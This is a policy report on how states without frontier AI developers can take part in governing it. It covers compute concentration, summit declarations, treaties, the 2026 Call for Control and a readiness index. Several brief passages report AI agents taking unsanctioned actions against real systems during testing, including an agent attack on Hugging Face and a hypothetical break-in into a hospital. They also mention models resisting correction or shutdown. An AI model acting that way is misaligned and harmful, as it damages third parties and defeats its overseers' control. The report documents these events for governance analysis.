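# What states can contribute to the international governance of frontier AI

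## Where frontier AI is made and what governing it requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. Companies in the United States and China make almost all frontier models, but people in nearly every country use them. Governments of countries without such companies now write rules for these models, test them and negotiate over them. The international governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, tests, agreements and common institutions through which states try to limit the harm these models can do.

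### What training a frontier model takes

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict pieces of text (and often images or sound), and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each wrong guess. In post-training, the developer rewards useful answers and sound reasoning, and teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. So most of what a model can do, and much of what it will refuse to do, is in place before any customer uses it.

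The effort is usually measured by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in the training run. Lawmakers use this measure too, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two legal thresholds based on it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, reserves the term "frontier model" for models above 10²⁶. Neither threshold quite matches the ordinary meaning of "frontier", because both are fixed in law while the state of the art keeps moving.

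Size is also an imperfect stand-in for ability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

Developers rarely publish what a frontier training run costs. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a run of 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. California's threshold is a thousand times higher, so at the same price per operation, a run that reached it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This estimate is crude because newer chips do more work per dollar and it excludes salaries and failed experiments.

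According to Stanford HAI, leading models train for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and those using the most compute, such as Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts during training. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

Few organisations can assemble the chips, electricity, engineers and money a developer needs, all at the same time and before it has a product to sell. Of the 95 notable models in the 2025 data, industry produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and computing hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

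### How concentrated development is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides the newest estimate of how compute is distributed between countries, using customs records and domestic production data to work out where AI chips have gone. The figures for models and investment are from Stanford HAI.

| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
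| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 9 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion (83%) | $12.4 billion (4%) | $46.4 billion (13%) |

South Korea accounts for five of the nine models in the last column, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong for one each. The count covers only selected places and relies on Epoch's hand-picked list of models, so it indicates a pattern but is not complete.

The Chinese column is the least certain. Private investment leaves out state money, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. On hardware, the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures in Epoch's separate data on computing clusters as lower bounds, because China publishes so little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (the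 Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement) entered China illicitly through 2025. The American lead in investment also doesn't imply an equally large lead in performance. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, by Stanford HAI's measure.

All of these corrections favour China, and none improves any other country's position. Some of what is listed in the "everywhere else" column belongs there only geographically. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the cloud. For example, Epoch AI records that the Emirati company G42 will build the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies.

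### Why the risks travel

A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. The same is true of help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

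AI models are available far outside the countries where their developers are based. In 2025, companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, a connection that lets a programmer anywhere send requests to the model. Others were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Adoption can also be higher in countries that develop fewer models. Stanford HAI puts adoption of generative AI at 61% of the population in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, while the United States ranks 24th, at 28.3%.

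AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, can also cause harm across borders more directly, because an agent with internet access can reach a server abroad as easily as one in its own country. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing, not everyday use. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, Schwab and colleagues report.

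Some harms depend on local choices, such as how a bank or ministry uses a model. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, concludes that states outside the frontier should focus on governing how models are deployed. This is sensible where the deployer can prevent the harm. It helps much less when the danger comes from a capability of the model itself that a malicious user can access without going through a regulated local business.

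### Building, examining and governing

Building, examining and governing frontier AI models take different people and different powers, but debates about national AI policy tend to blur them together. Building a model means training it. Examining it means testing what it can do or tends to do, including whether its safeguards hold. Governing it means setting rules for the companies that make, sell or use it, and enforcing those rules. A country without a frontier developer can therefore still have a say, and one with an ambitious AI law may not know what the models do.

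Kenya hosts no frontier developer, but it is drafting duties for the companies that provide general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count its drafts, along with Nigeria's, among the most demanding in the twenty jurisdictions they cover. Suppose a draft becomes law, and a developer in California then reports that its model passed every safety test. Kenya can require that report without ever having trained a model, but checking whether it is true requires running tests on the model itself. Unless the developer gives Kenyan evaluators access to the model, Kenya must rely on the developer, a foreign AI safety institute (a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI) or another outside examiner.

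This dependence affects rich countries too. In a Chatham House analysis cited in the same comparison, Wilkinson and colleagues name private firms' control over data about model capabilities as a structural barrier to global coordination.

### Four conditions for contributing

Technical capacity is the staff, tools, compute and security that a state needs to examine a model and judge the result. An institute needs security because it may hold material worth stealing, such as an unreleased model or a list of the prompts that break its safeguards. Counts of public supercomputers give a rough idea of how uneven this capacity is. Stanford HAI counted 85 state-owned or part-public AI supercomputers in China in 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, against 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa and 2 in South Asia. The gap is smaller in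 practice for states that only want to test frontier models, because they don't have to train one and can often rent what the tests require.

Institutional capacity consists of the laws, mandates, agencies and procedures that let a state act on what it knows. Financial capacity is the money it can commit every year to experts, testing, regulators and negotiation. Steady funding matters as much as the amount, because evaluators whose grant runs out after one round of tests will not be available to test the next model.

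A state can slowly build up all of this at home and still lack model access. Model access means what an outside examiner is allowed to see or use of a model, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest level, an examiner uses the same public version as everyone else. Greater access can include unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, and the developer's internal records. The developer decides how much access to give, and its home government can push it to give more or less.

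Developers disclose little by default. By Stanford HAI's count, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and several of the largest developers no longer disclose parameter counts or training duration. Open-weight models are a partial exception because an examiner can download them without asking permission, but the company may still withhold the training data and internal test results.

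*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls guaranteed access to frontier models a necessary condition for middle powers to benefit from the technology. It warns that a state which relies on Washington or Beijing for that access invites coercion. An examiner needs much more than permission to use a model, but the dependence is the same, and a state that fears losing ordinary use of a model is poorly placed to demand to examine it.

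A state needs all of these conditions, because strength in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of the literature on AI sovereignty, describes regulators with strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Conversely, Schwab and colleagues find that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it discovers. Skilled evaluators who can reach only the public version of a model may learn that it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, but not what it would explain with the refusals removed. Deep access, in turn, is of little use to a ministry where nobody can design the test.

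A law that requires companies to report serious incidents can provide some useful information even where the regulator cannot test a model. A state can also use another state's test results if it has reason to trust them, but it then depends on that state and has no independent way of noticing when the results are wrong.

### Which states are which

The United States and China are in a group of their own because they host the frontier developers. Writers on AI call the states just outside this group "middle powers", a term borrowed from international relations, where its meaning was already disputed. Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses it for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. The European Council on Foreign Relations uses it for the EU and economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada,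 India, Japan and South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position rather than its wealth. It hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some say over how models are used and what their developers must demonstrate. The definition includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, and treats the EU as a jurisdiction in its own right. This wider definition is better for questions of oversight, because a purely economic test would exclude governments that are writing some of the stricter rules.

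France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of compute indicate that, as of 30 July 2026, neither had trained one above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both countries therefore count as middle powers for now. That could change. Epoch AI's data include a one-gigawatt campus planned in France for 2028, with Mistral as a user. South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than France and Canada together, but it is still a middle power because a model can be notable without being at the frontier.

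The Global South consists of the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific; some authors prefer "Global Majority". The label describes income and history, so a country can also be a middle power, as India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria are. Most countries of the Global South, however, lack a large market and do little to regulate frontier models.

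Even so, interest is growing. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though its count covers what governments publish, not what they carry out. According to the same survey, the next difficulty is regulatory capacity, especially in Africa, where many countries have no formal strategy yet.

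## Which states are expected to take part, and what they are asked to do

A national strategy commits only the government that published it. Since 2023, governments have also made promises to one another about advanced AI at a series of summits, in a European treaty, at the United Nations and in a new organisation founded in Shanghai. Most of these promises have no legal force, but they are useful evidence of what states think they should do, because each text sets out tasks, even if it is often unclear who should carry them out.

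### Four summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control (quoted in Computer Weekly). They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based policies at home, cooperating where they saw fit. Nearly any state can do this much with a few good scientific advisers and a ministry that can draft a policy.

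The summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release, Quartz reported. This takes far more work, since someone has to run the tests, and fewer governments agreed to do it, with China among those that did not.

The participants split further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders of only ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. They welcomed an annexed plan for cooperation on AI safety science and called for narrower digital divides between and within countries, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. The plan led to a network of AI safety institutes, whose members would monitor incidents and exchange information about models' capabilities and limitations, though a state without an institute has little such information to exchange.

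At a separate session in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies also promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they would set themselves.

France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which had a broader subject. Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) mentions participants from more than 100 countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries as signatories, including China. The African Union Commission also signed. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national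 security. Signatories endorsed open, inclusive and ethical AI and wider access to it. These are aims of development policy more than of oversight, and a government can pursue them without examining a model.

More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It has the widest support of the four agreements but is one of the least demanding. Its initiatives are voluntary and consist largely of sharing tools, examples and training material, whereas the small group in Seoul took on work that requires a testing body. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that states are ready to oversee frontier AI.

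### A treaty, a dialogue and an organisation

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states that ratify it to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These states must also address the risks from private companies, though each may choose how. They must assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and report regularly to the other parties.

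The article on oversight is the most demanding for a small administration. It requires each party to have at least one body that can supervise compliance independently, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, but it does not require that this body have access to models. The treaty also excludes national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use, so a party could comply in full without ever seeing an unreleased frontier model.

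Every UN member state may take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with a scientific panel. The first full meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers meet there to compare their experience of safety, human rights, capacity gaps and the fit between national rules. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. The two chairs write a summary, so delegates do not negotiate a text line by line. A government needs only an informed delegation and the money to send it, but a government that has never tested a model or handled an incident will have little first-hand experience to share.

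China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China has presented it as a place to coordinate development plans, rules and technical standards, and to help poorer countries build up their own AI, partly through training. Unlike signatories of a declaration, members of an organisation take on obligations to provide its secretariat with a budget and delegates every year. Helping to run the organisation does not in itself limit what a frontier developer may do.

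| Commitment | Participants | Notable absentees | Legal force | Task for states | Capacity it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia, South Africa | None | Study frontier risks together; write risk-based policies | Scientific advisers, policy staff |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, all of Africa and Latin America | None | Support safety institutes and link them | A testing body with staff, compute and model access |
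| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | None | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Experts who can relate test results to harm |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 countries by a press count | United States, Britain | None | Widen access; promote open and ethical AI | Digital infrastructure, development funds |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Neither of the two leaders | None | Share tools, examples and training | Staff who can use and adapt them |
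| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Negotiators: 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | China, India, all of Africa | Binding on states that ratify | Protect rights; assess risks; supervise compliance | An independent regulator with powers, experts and money |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Open to all UN members | None by rule | None | Compare experience | Informed diplomats, travel funds |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries | United States | Founding agreement | Cooperate on development, standards and training | Delegates, regular contributions |

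### Who was in the room

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five of them are Latin American. None is from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Nigeria and Indonesia, for example, had no part in writing the text, and could join only after the treaty is in force, the Council has invited them and every existing party has consented.

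Different states are missing from different agreements. India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, co-chaired one summit and hosted another, but took no part in the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations. Brazil was at Bletchley and also stayed out of those negotiations. South Africa did not sign at Bletchley, but its president endorsed a stronger text in 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Each host chooses which states to invite, and each government decides whether to sign, so there is no stable group of participating states that a reformer could simply enlarge.

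### The Call for Control, demand by demand

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly. It followed incidents with AI agents that summer, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software repository Hugging Face, which The Straits Times recounts in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that his country signed because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards have to as well. Most states without a frontier developer could give the same reason.

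Press reports differ on who signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, made up of the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, two of them from Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries a day later. The Straits Times calls Singapore the only Asian signatory, but the official list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

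Eleven of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye. Australia and Canada also signed. Kenya and South Africa signed but no Latin American country did, which is almost the reverse of the pattern in the Council of Europe's negotiations. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but her signature does not commit France or any other EU member state. Member states that wanted to be on the list, such as Germany and Spain, signed for themselves.

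The text contains three demands, one on companies, one on governments and regional organisations, and one on UN members. Each combines jobs that different people are responsible for.

| Task | Who would have to do it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Write transparent safety protocols | Frontier developers | Internal safety staff, willingness to publish |
| Make testing before release compulsory | Lawmakers where developers are based or sell | Legal power over the developer |
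| Evaluate models independently | Safety institutes, private evaluators | Experts, compute, security |
| Give evaluators enough access | Developers, with their home governments' consent | Secure arrangements, permission |
| Agree common standards | Governments, regional and standards bodies | Specialists available for years of meetings |
| Share reports of serious incidents | Developers, then national authorities | A duty to report, shared definitions, a secure channel |
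| Give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Richer governments as funders, others as hosts | Lasting budgets and posts |
| Explore and create an international institution | UN member states | Negotiators, political agreement, money |
| Verify that actors meet the standards | The institution, with developers and host states | Inspectors, access, consent |
| Define capability thresholds and notice when a model crosses one | The institution, evaluators and developers | Agreed tests, prompt reporting |

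The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", but it isn't clear who would make the testing mandatory. On a literal reading, a company would impose the duty on itself and could lift it again. If the signatories meant a legal duty, a legislature has to create it, and the two governments with the most direct power over frontier developers have not signed. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in its market, but Iceland and Moldova can hardly do so alone.

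Access is a similar problem. The signatories want qualified evaluators to get "sufficient access to assess risks", but they don't name anyone to decide who is qualified or how much access is sufficient. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Such an order could shut out a foreign evaluator even if the developer were willing to give access. The G7 leaders, meeting in Évian that month, then discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, but it was meant for cyberdefence rather than evaluation.

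Shared incident reporting involves several steps and can fail at each. Someone at the company has to notice the event and decide that it is serious. A law or contract must oblige the company to tell an authority, and the authority needs staff who understand the report. The governments it then shares the report with must use the same definition of "serious" and be able to keep the report confidential. Most of the countries that signed have no frontier developer to report to them. They would mainly receive reports from other governments, plus whatever they learn from incidents on their own territory. That local information could be valuable, because a victim may discover a break-in before the developer does.

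Governments also promise to ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is the only part of the Call that directly addresses unequal capacity, and it does not specify an amount of funding, a deadline or a provider. Kenya is both a signatory and a likely beneficiary.

The signatories are most cautious about the international institution, which they want UN members only to "explore". Støre has compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports, but the Call gives no one a right to inspect. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency or binding testing regime, and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting of states. The Call leaves others to set them, although ministers in Seoul had agreed to identify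 such thresholds more than two years earlier, in 2024.

### Would enforcing existing law be quicker?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the whole effort is misguided. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians have misdescribed the problem, because they are losing control of the companies and not of a technology. He says a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, during which the companies can carry on undisturbed. According to cash.ch, he instead wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

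He is probably right about the timing. The Council of Europe convention took about two years to negotiate, even though the states involved already agreed on a good deal and the United States took part. An institution with verification powers would be harder to agree on, especially with China and the United States both outside the initiative. His criticism is also particularly awkward for von der Leyen, who signed the call for new oversight while her own institution, the European Commission, already held some of the powers to provide it by enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

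The Call's text contains part of an answer. Its signatories say that industry and governments must act now and that any new institution should build on existing mechanisms. They do not ask regulators to wait. Spielkamp's remedy also depends on Brussels and Washington. Kenya and Kazakhstan benefit if those two authorities enforce their laws vigorously, but they cannot make that happen, and they would not learn what a model can do from a fine that somebody else imposed. Laws against computer attacks were written for human intruders, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove intent when an agent broke in during a test that its developer had badly contained. These laws also do nothing about a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

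Negotiation and the enforcement of existing law compete mainly for attention and staff. A government with twenty AI specialists cannot send ten of them to a negotiation and still investigate companies at full strength. Enforcing existing law first seems the better use of the EU's staff. A state whose laws do not apply to the developers has more to gain from negotiating, even though negotiation is slow.

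### What changed in November

The Call stayed open for further endorsements. The clearest progress since then has come through a separate text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Macron presented on 9 November 2026. Its signatories cite the Call for Control among the efforts that helped prepare for it. Published lists of these signatories also differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six countries: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day after the signing, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list is more convincing because its nine names are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to the French communiqué summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos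 y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

France, Japan and Britain, three of the absentees from September, have thus accepted many of the same aims, though this does not amount to endorsing the Call for Control. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa endorsed it but are not on the Paris list. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the US nor China signed.

Companies signed too, which is the bigger novelty. The nine on the Dutch list include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. In return, the language about testing became softer. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. Instead of setting up an international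 institution, the signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident information would help.

Governments took on several jobs that the Call for Control does not mention. They are to:

- publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone
- offer whistleblowers confidential channels, so that a company's employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation
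- clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

A public repository of evaluation findings would help states that cannot run their own tests, unless evaluators withhold the important ones as sensitive. Whistleblower channels are cheaper, but most of the people with something to report work in the United States or China. A channel in Sierra Leone or Finland might still be useful to them if they trusted it, but it could do little to protect them from an employer in California.

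The strongest commitment in the text requires signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Sierra Leone can honour it by recognising another country's standards, which may be sensible for a small administration, but it then depends on the judgement of whoever wrote them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. A company that signs and does nothing faces no penalty unless a national authority already has one to impose.

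Some of the cooperation is bilateral. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers met and agreed to explore closer work between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* sets out a plan to share testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. Norway can gain expertise faster this way than by waiting for a UN institution to be set up. The arrangement is open to Norway partly because it has things to offer in return, including clean energy and research. Poorer signatories of the Call have less to offer.

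### What Washington and Beijing have settled between themselves

American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September 2026 as part of their economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, terms that official accounts of such meetings often use. Later that week, Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House, and the two agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

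The US and China have little common ground, even on what to call their dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to speak of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but China called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports remarks that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made on 10 November about the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents through a direct channel. Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent also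 warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two governments intend to compare testing methods and report serious incidents to each other, which is some of what the Call's signatories want done for everyone. None of this limits what either country may build, but it is a real gain for safety if it works, because a misread incident between the two could be dangerous for everyone.

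Other governments gain indirectly. Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a hospital's servers in Nairobi. An alert from Washington to Beijing would not help the hospital, and nothing the two sides have announced obliges either of them to warn Kenya. A third country also has no say in what counts as a serious incident and no right to see the testing methods the two exchange. It can ask Washington or Beijing for the information as a favour, get it from a friendly institute, or make reporting a condition of selling models in its market, if that market is large enough for the developer to care.

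Britain hopes to bring the separate tracks together. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's upcoming presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies. The United States holds the presidency before Britain and hosts the summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

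## How countries' readiness is measured

The declarations and calls of the past three years set tasks for governments but don't show which governments can carry them out. Researchers try to measure this with readiness indices. They break readiness into questions, look for evidence on each country and turn the answers into grades. The newest index for frontier AI is part of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November as the first of a planned annual series. The report defines governance readiness as how well a country has prepared for the risks of frontier AI, as far as anyone can confirm from public sources.

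### Choosing countries, questions and evidence

The organisation assessed 24 countries. Thirteen are high-income, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Eight are upper-middle-income: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam. The other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are grouped together as lower-middle- and low-income countries.

The organisation chose countries to cover different stages of development and styles of governance, but it also considered how much information each one publishes. This is practical, but it probably makes the results look better than a worldwide average would, since a government that publishes little may also have fewer measures in place. The sample omits Kenya and Nigeria, as well as Norway and Finland, which launched the Call for Control. The organisation warns against extending the findings to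 countries outside the sample.

It then split readiness into six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. These contain 22 indicators, which are divided into 130 yes-or-no questions for a researcher to answer. One question is whether the country has a national AI safety institute. Another is whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

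Evidence must come from primary sources such as laws, official gazettes, standards catalogues and membership lists. Researchers could use news reports to find a document but not as a substitute for it. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions count if they took place between January 2024 and that date. A general data-protection law does not count unless it explicitly covers AI. Adopting a rule does not count as carrying it out.

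France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU regulations that apply to them directly, so one EU law raises the grades of three of the 24 countries, even where the European Commission enforces it. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement where they looked. The organisation acknowledges that the arrangement may still exist, but it does not adjust the grades for this.

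### From answers to grades

On each indicator, a country gets one of five grades: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Researchers check the conditions for an S first and work downwards until the country meets a full set. They do not add up the yeses. For example, the indicator for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, has four questions:

- Have domestic institutions published the results of such attacks on specific models or systems?
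- Do arrangements exist for assessing safety before release?
- Have domestic institutions published test results for whole systems or agents?
- Is there official guidance on testing methods?

An S requires published attacks, assessment before release and system-level results. A country without assessment before release can still get an A, as can one without published attacks if it has everything else on the list. Published attacks alone are enough for a B, but a country with only system-level results and official guidance gets a C. That is reasonable if attacking a real model is better proof of skill than writing guidance, but this is a judgement built into the index, and a different one would produce different grades.

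The World Internet Conference treats a rating of S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements" and reports the share of assessments that reach that level.

| Dimension | Assessments graded S or A | Share | Most widespread indicator | Least widespread indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 49 of 96 | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Government's own organisation, resources and oversight (7) |
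| Monitoring and response | 32 of 72 | 44% | Identifying and tracking risks (16) | Registers, audits and anomaly detection (6) |
| International coordination | 39 of 96 | 41% | Participation in international mechanisms (14) | Sharing risk information, joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 26 of 72 | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 33 of 96 | 34% | Safety research (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
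| Accountability | 26 of 96 | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The organisation publishes the shares. The counts in the second column are calculated from them, because in each row only one whole number gives the share shown after rounding.

The 51% result for institutions fits the published counts. Four indicators in 24 countries make 96 assessments, and 49 of these must be in the top two tiers, since 48 would give 50% and 50 would give 52%. The organisation states two of the four counts, 16 countries for standards and seven for the government's own organisation and resources. That leaves 26 for the other two indicators, AI laws and coordination between agencies. The organisation also reports that more than half of the countries, meaning at least 13, reach the top tiers on each of these, so both counts must be 13, although this is an inference.

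At most seven countries can be in the top tiers on all four indicators, because only seven are there for organisation and resources. The 51% therefore does not mean that half of the countries have sound institutions. Even the count of seven is a poor measure of funding. An A on this indicator requires a permanent body or post for AI governance and binding rules for the government's own use of AI, but a published budget is only one of several ways to meet the remaining condition. A country with a well-funded testing institute but no rules for how its ministries use AI would get a B at most.

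### Fourteen countries at the table, seven in the exercises

Fourteen countries have stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but only seven have them for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises. The grading conditions suggest that this is partly because attending meetings is easier than working together.

To get an A for participation, a country must have taken part in AI governance at a body such as the UN or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It must also be a participating member of the international standards committee on AI and do one more thing, such as host a conference. The committee membership also counts towards the standards indicator, which is one of the two with the highest count in the table.

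An A for sharing and exercises is harder to get. The country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024 and have a sharing agreement or a joint warning with another country. A government that exchanges warnings with its neighbours every week but has never joined such an exercise gets a B, so more than seven countries may share information in some form. The low number still matters, because states that have never practised together will find out only in a real incident whether their contact points and definitions work.

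For deployment controls and incident reporting, too, the top grades require evidence that the rules have been used. An authority must have restricted an AI system in some way, or have published records of handling an incident. This sensibly avoids rewarding laws that nobody applies, but it also lowers the grade of a country that has good rules and has had no occasion to use them. Such cases are probably more common in small markets than in large ones.

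### Rich and poor countries

High-income countries are better prepared overall, particularly in rules, safety research, evaluation, specialised bodies and compliance. Upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response, but are behind on accountability and international coordination. The combined lower-income group is about as prepared overall as the upper-middle-income group, and both are well below high-income countries. The lower-income group is weakest in technical safety and accountability. The World Internet Conference suggests that these countries could start by building institutions, taking part internationally and sharing knowledge.

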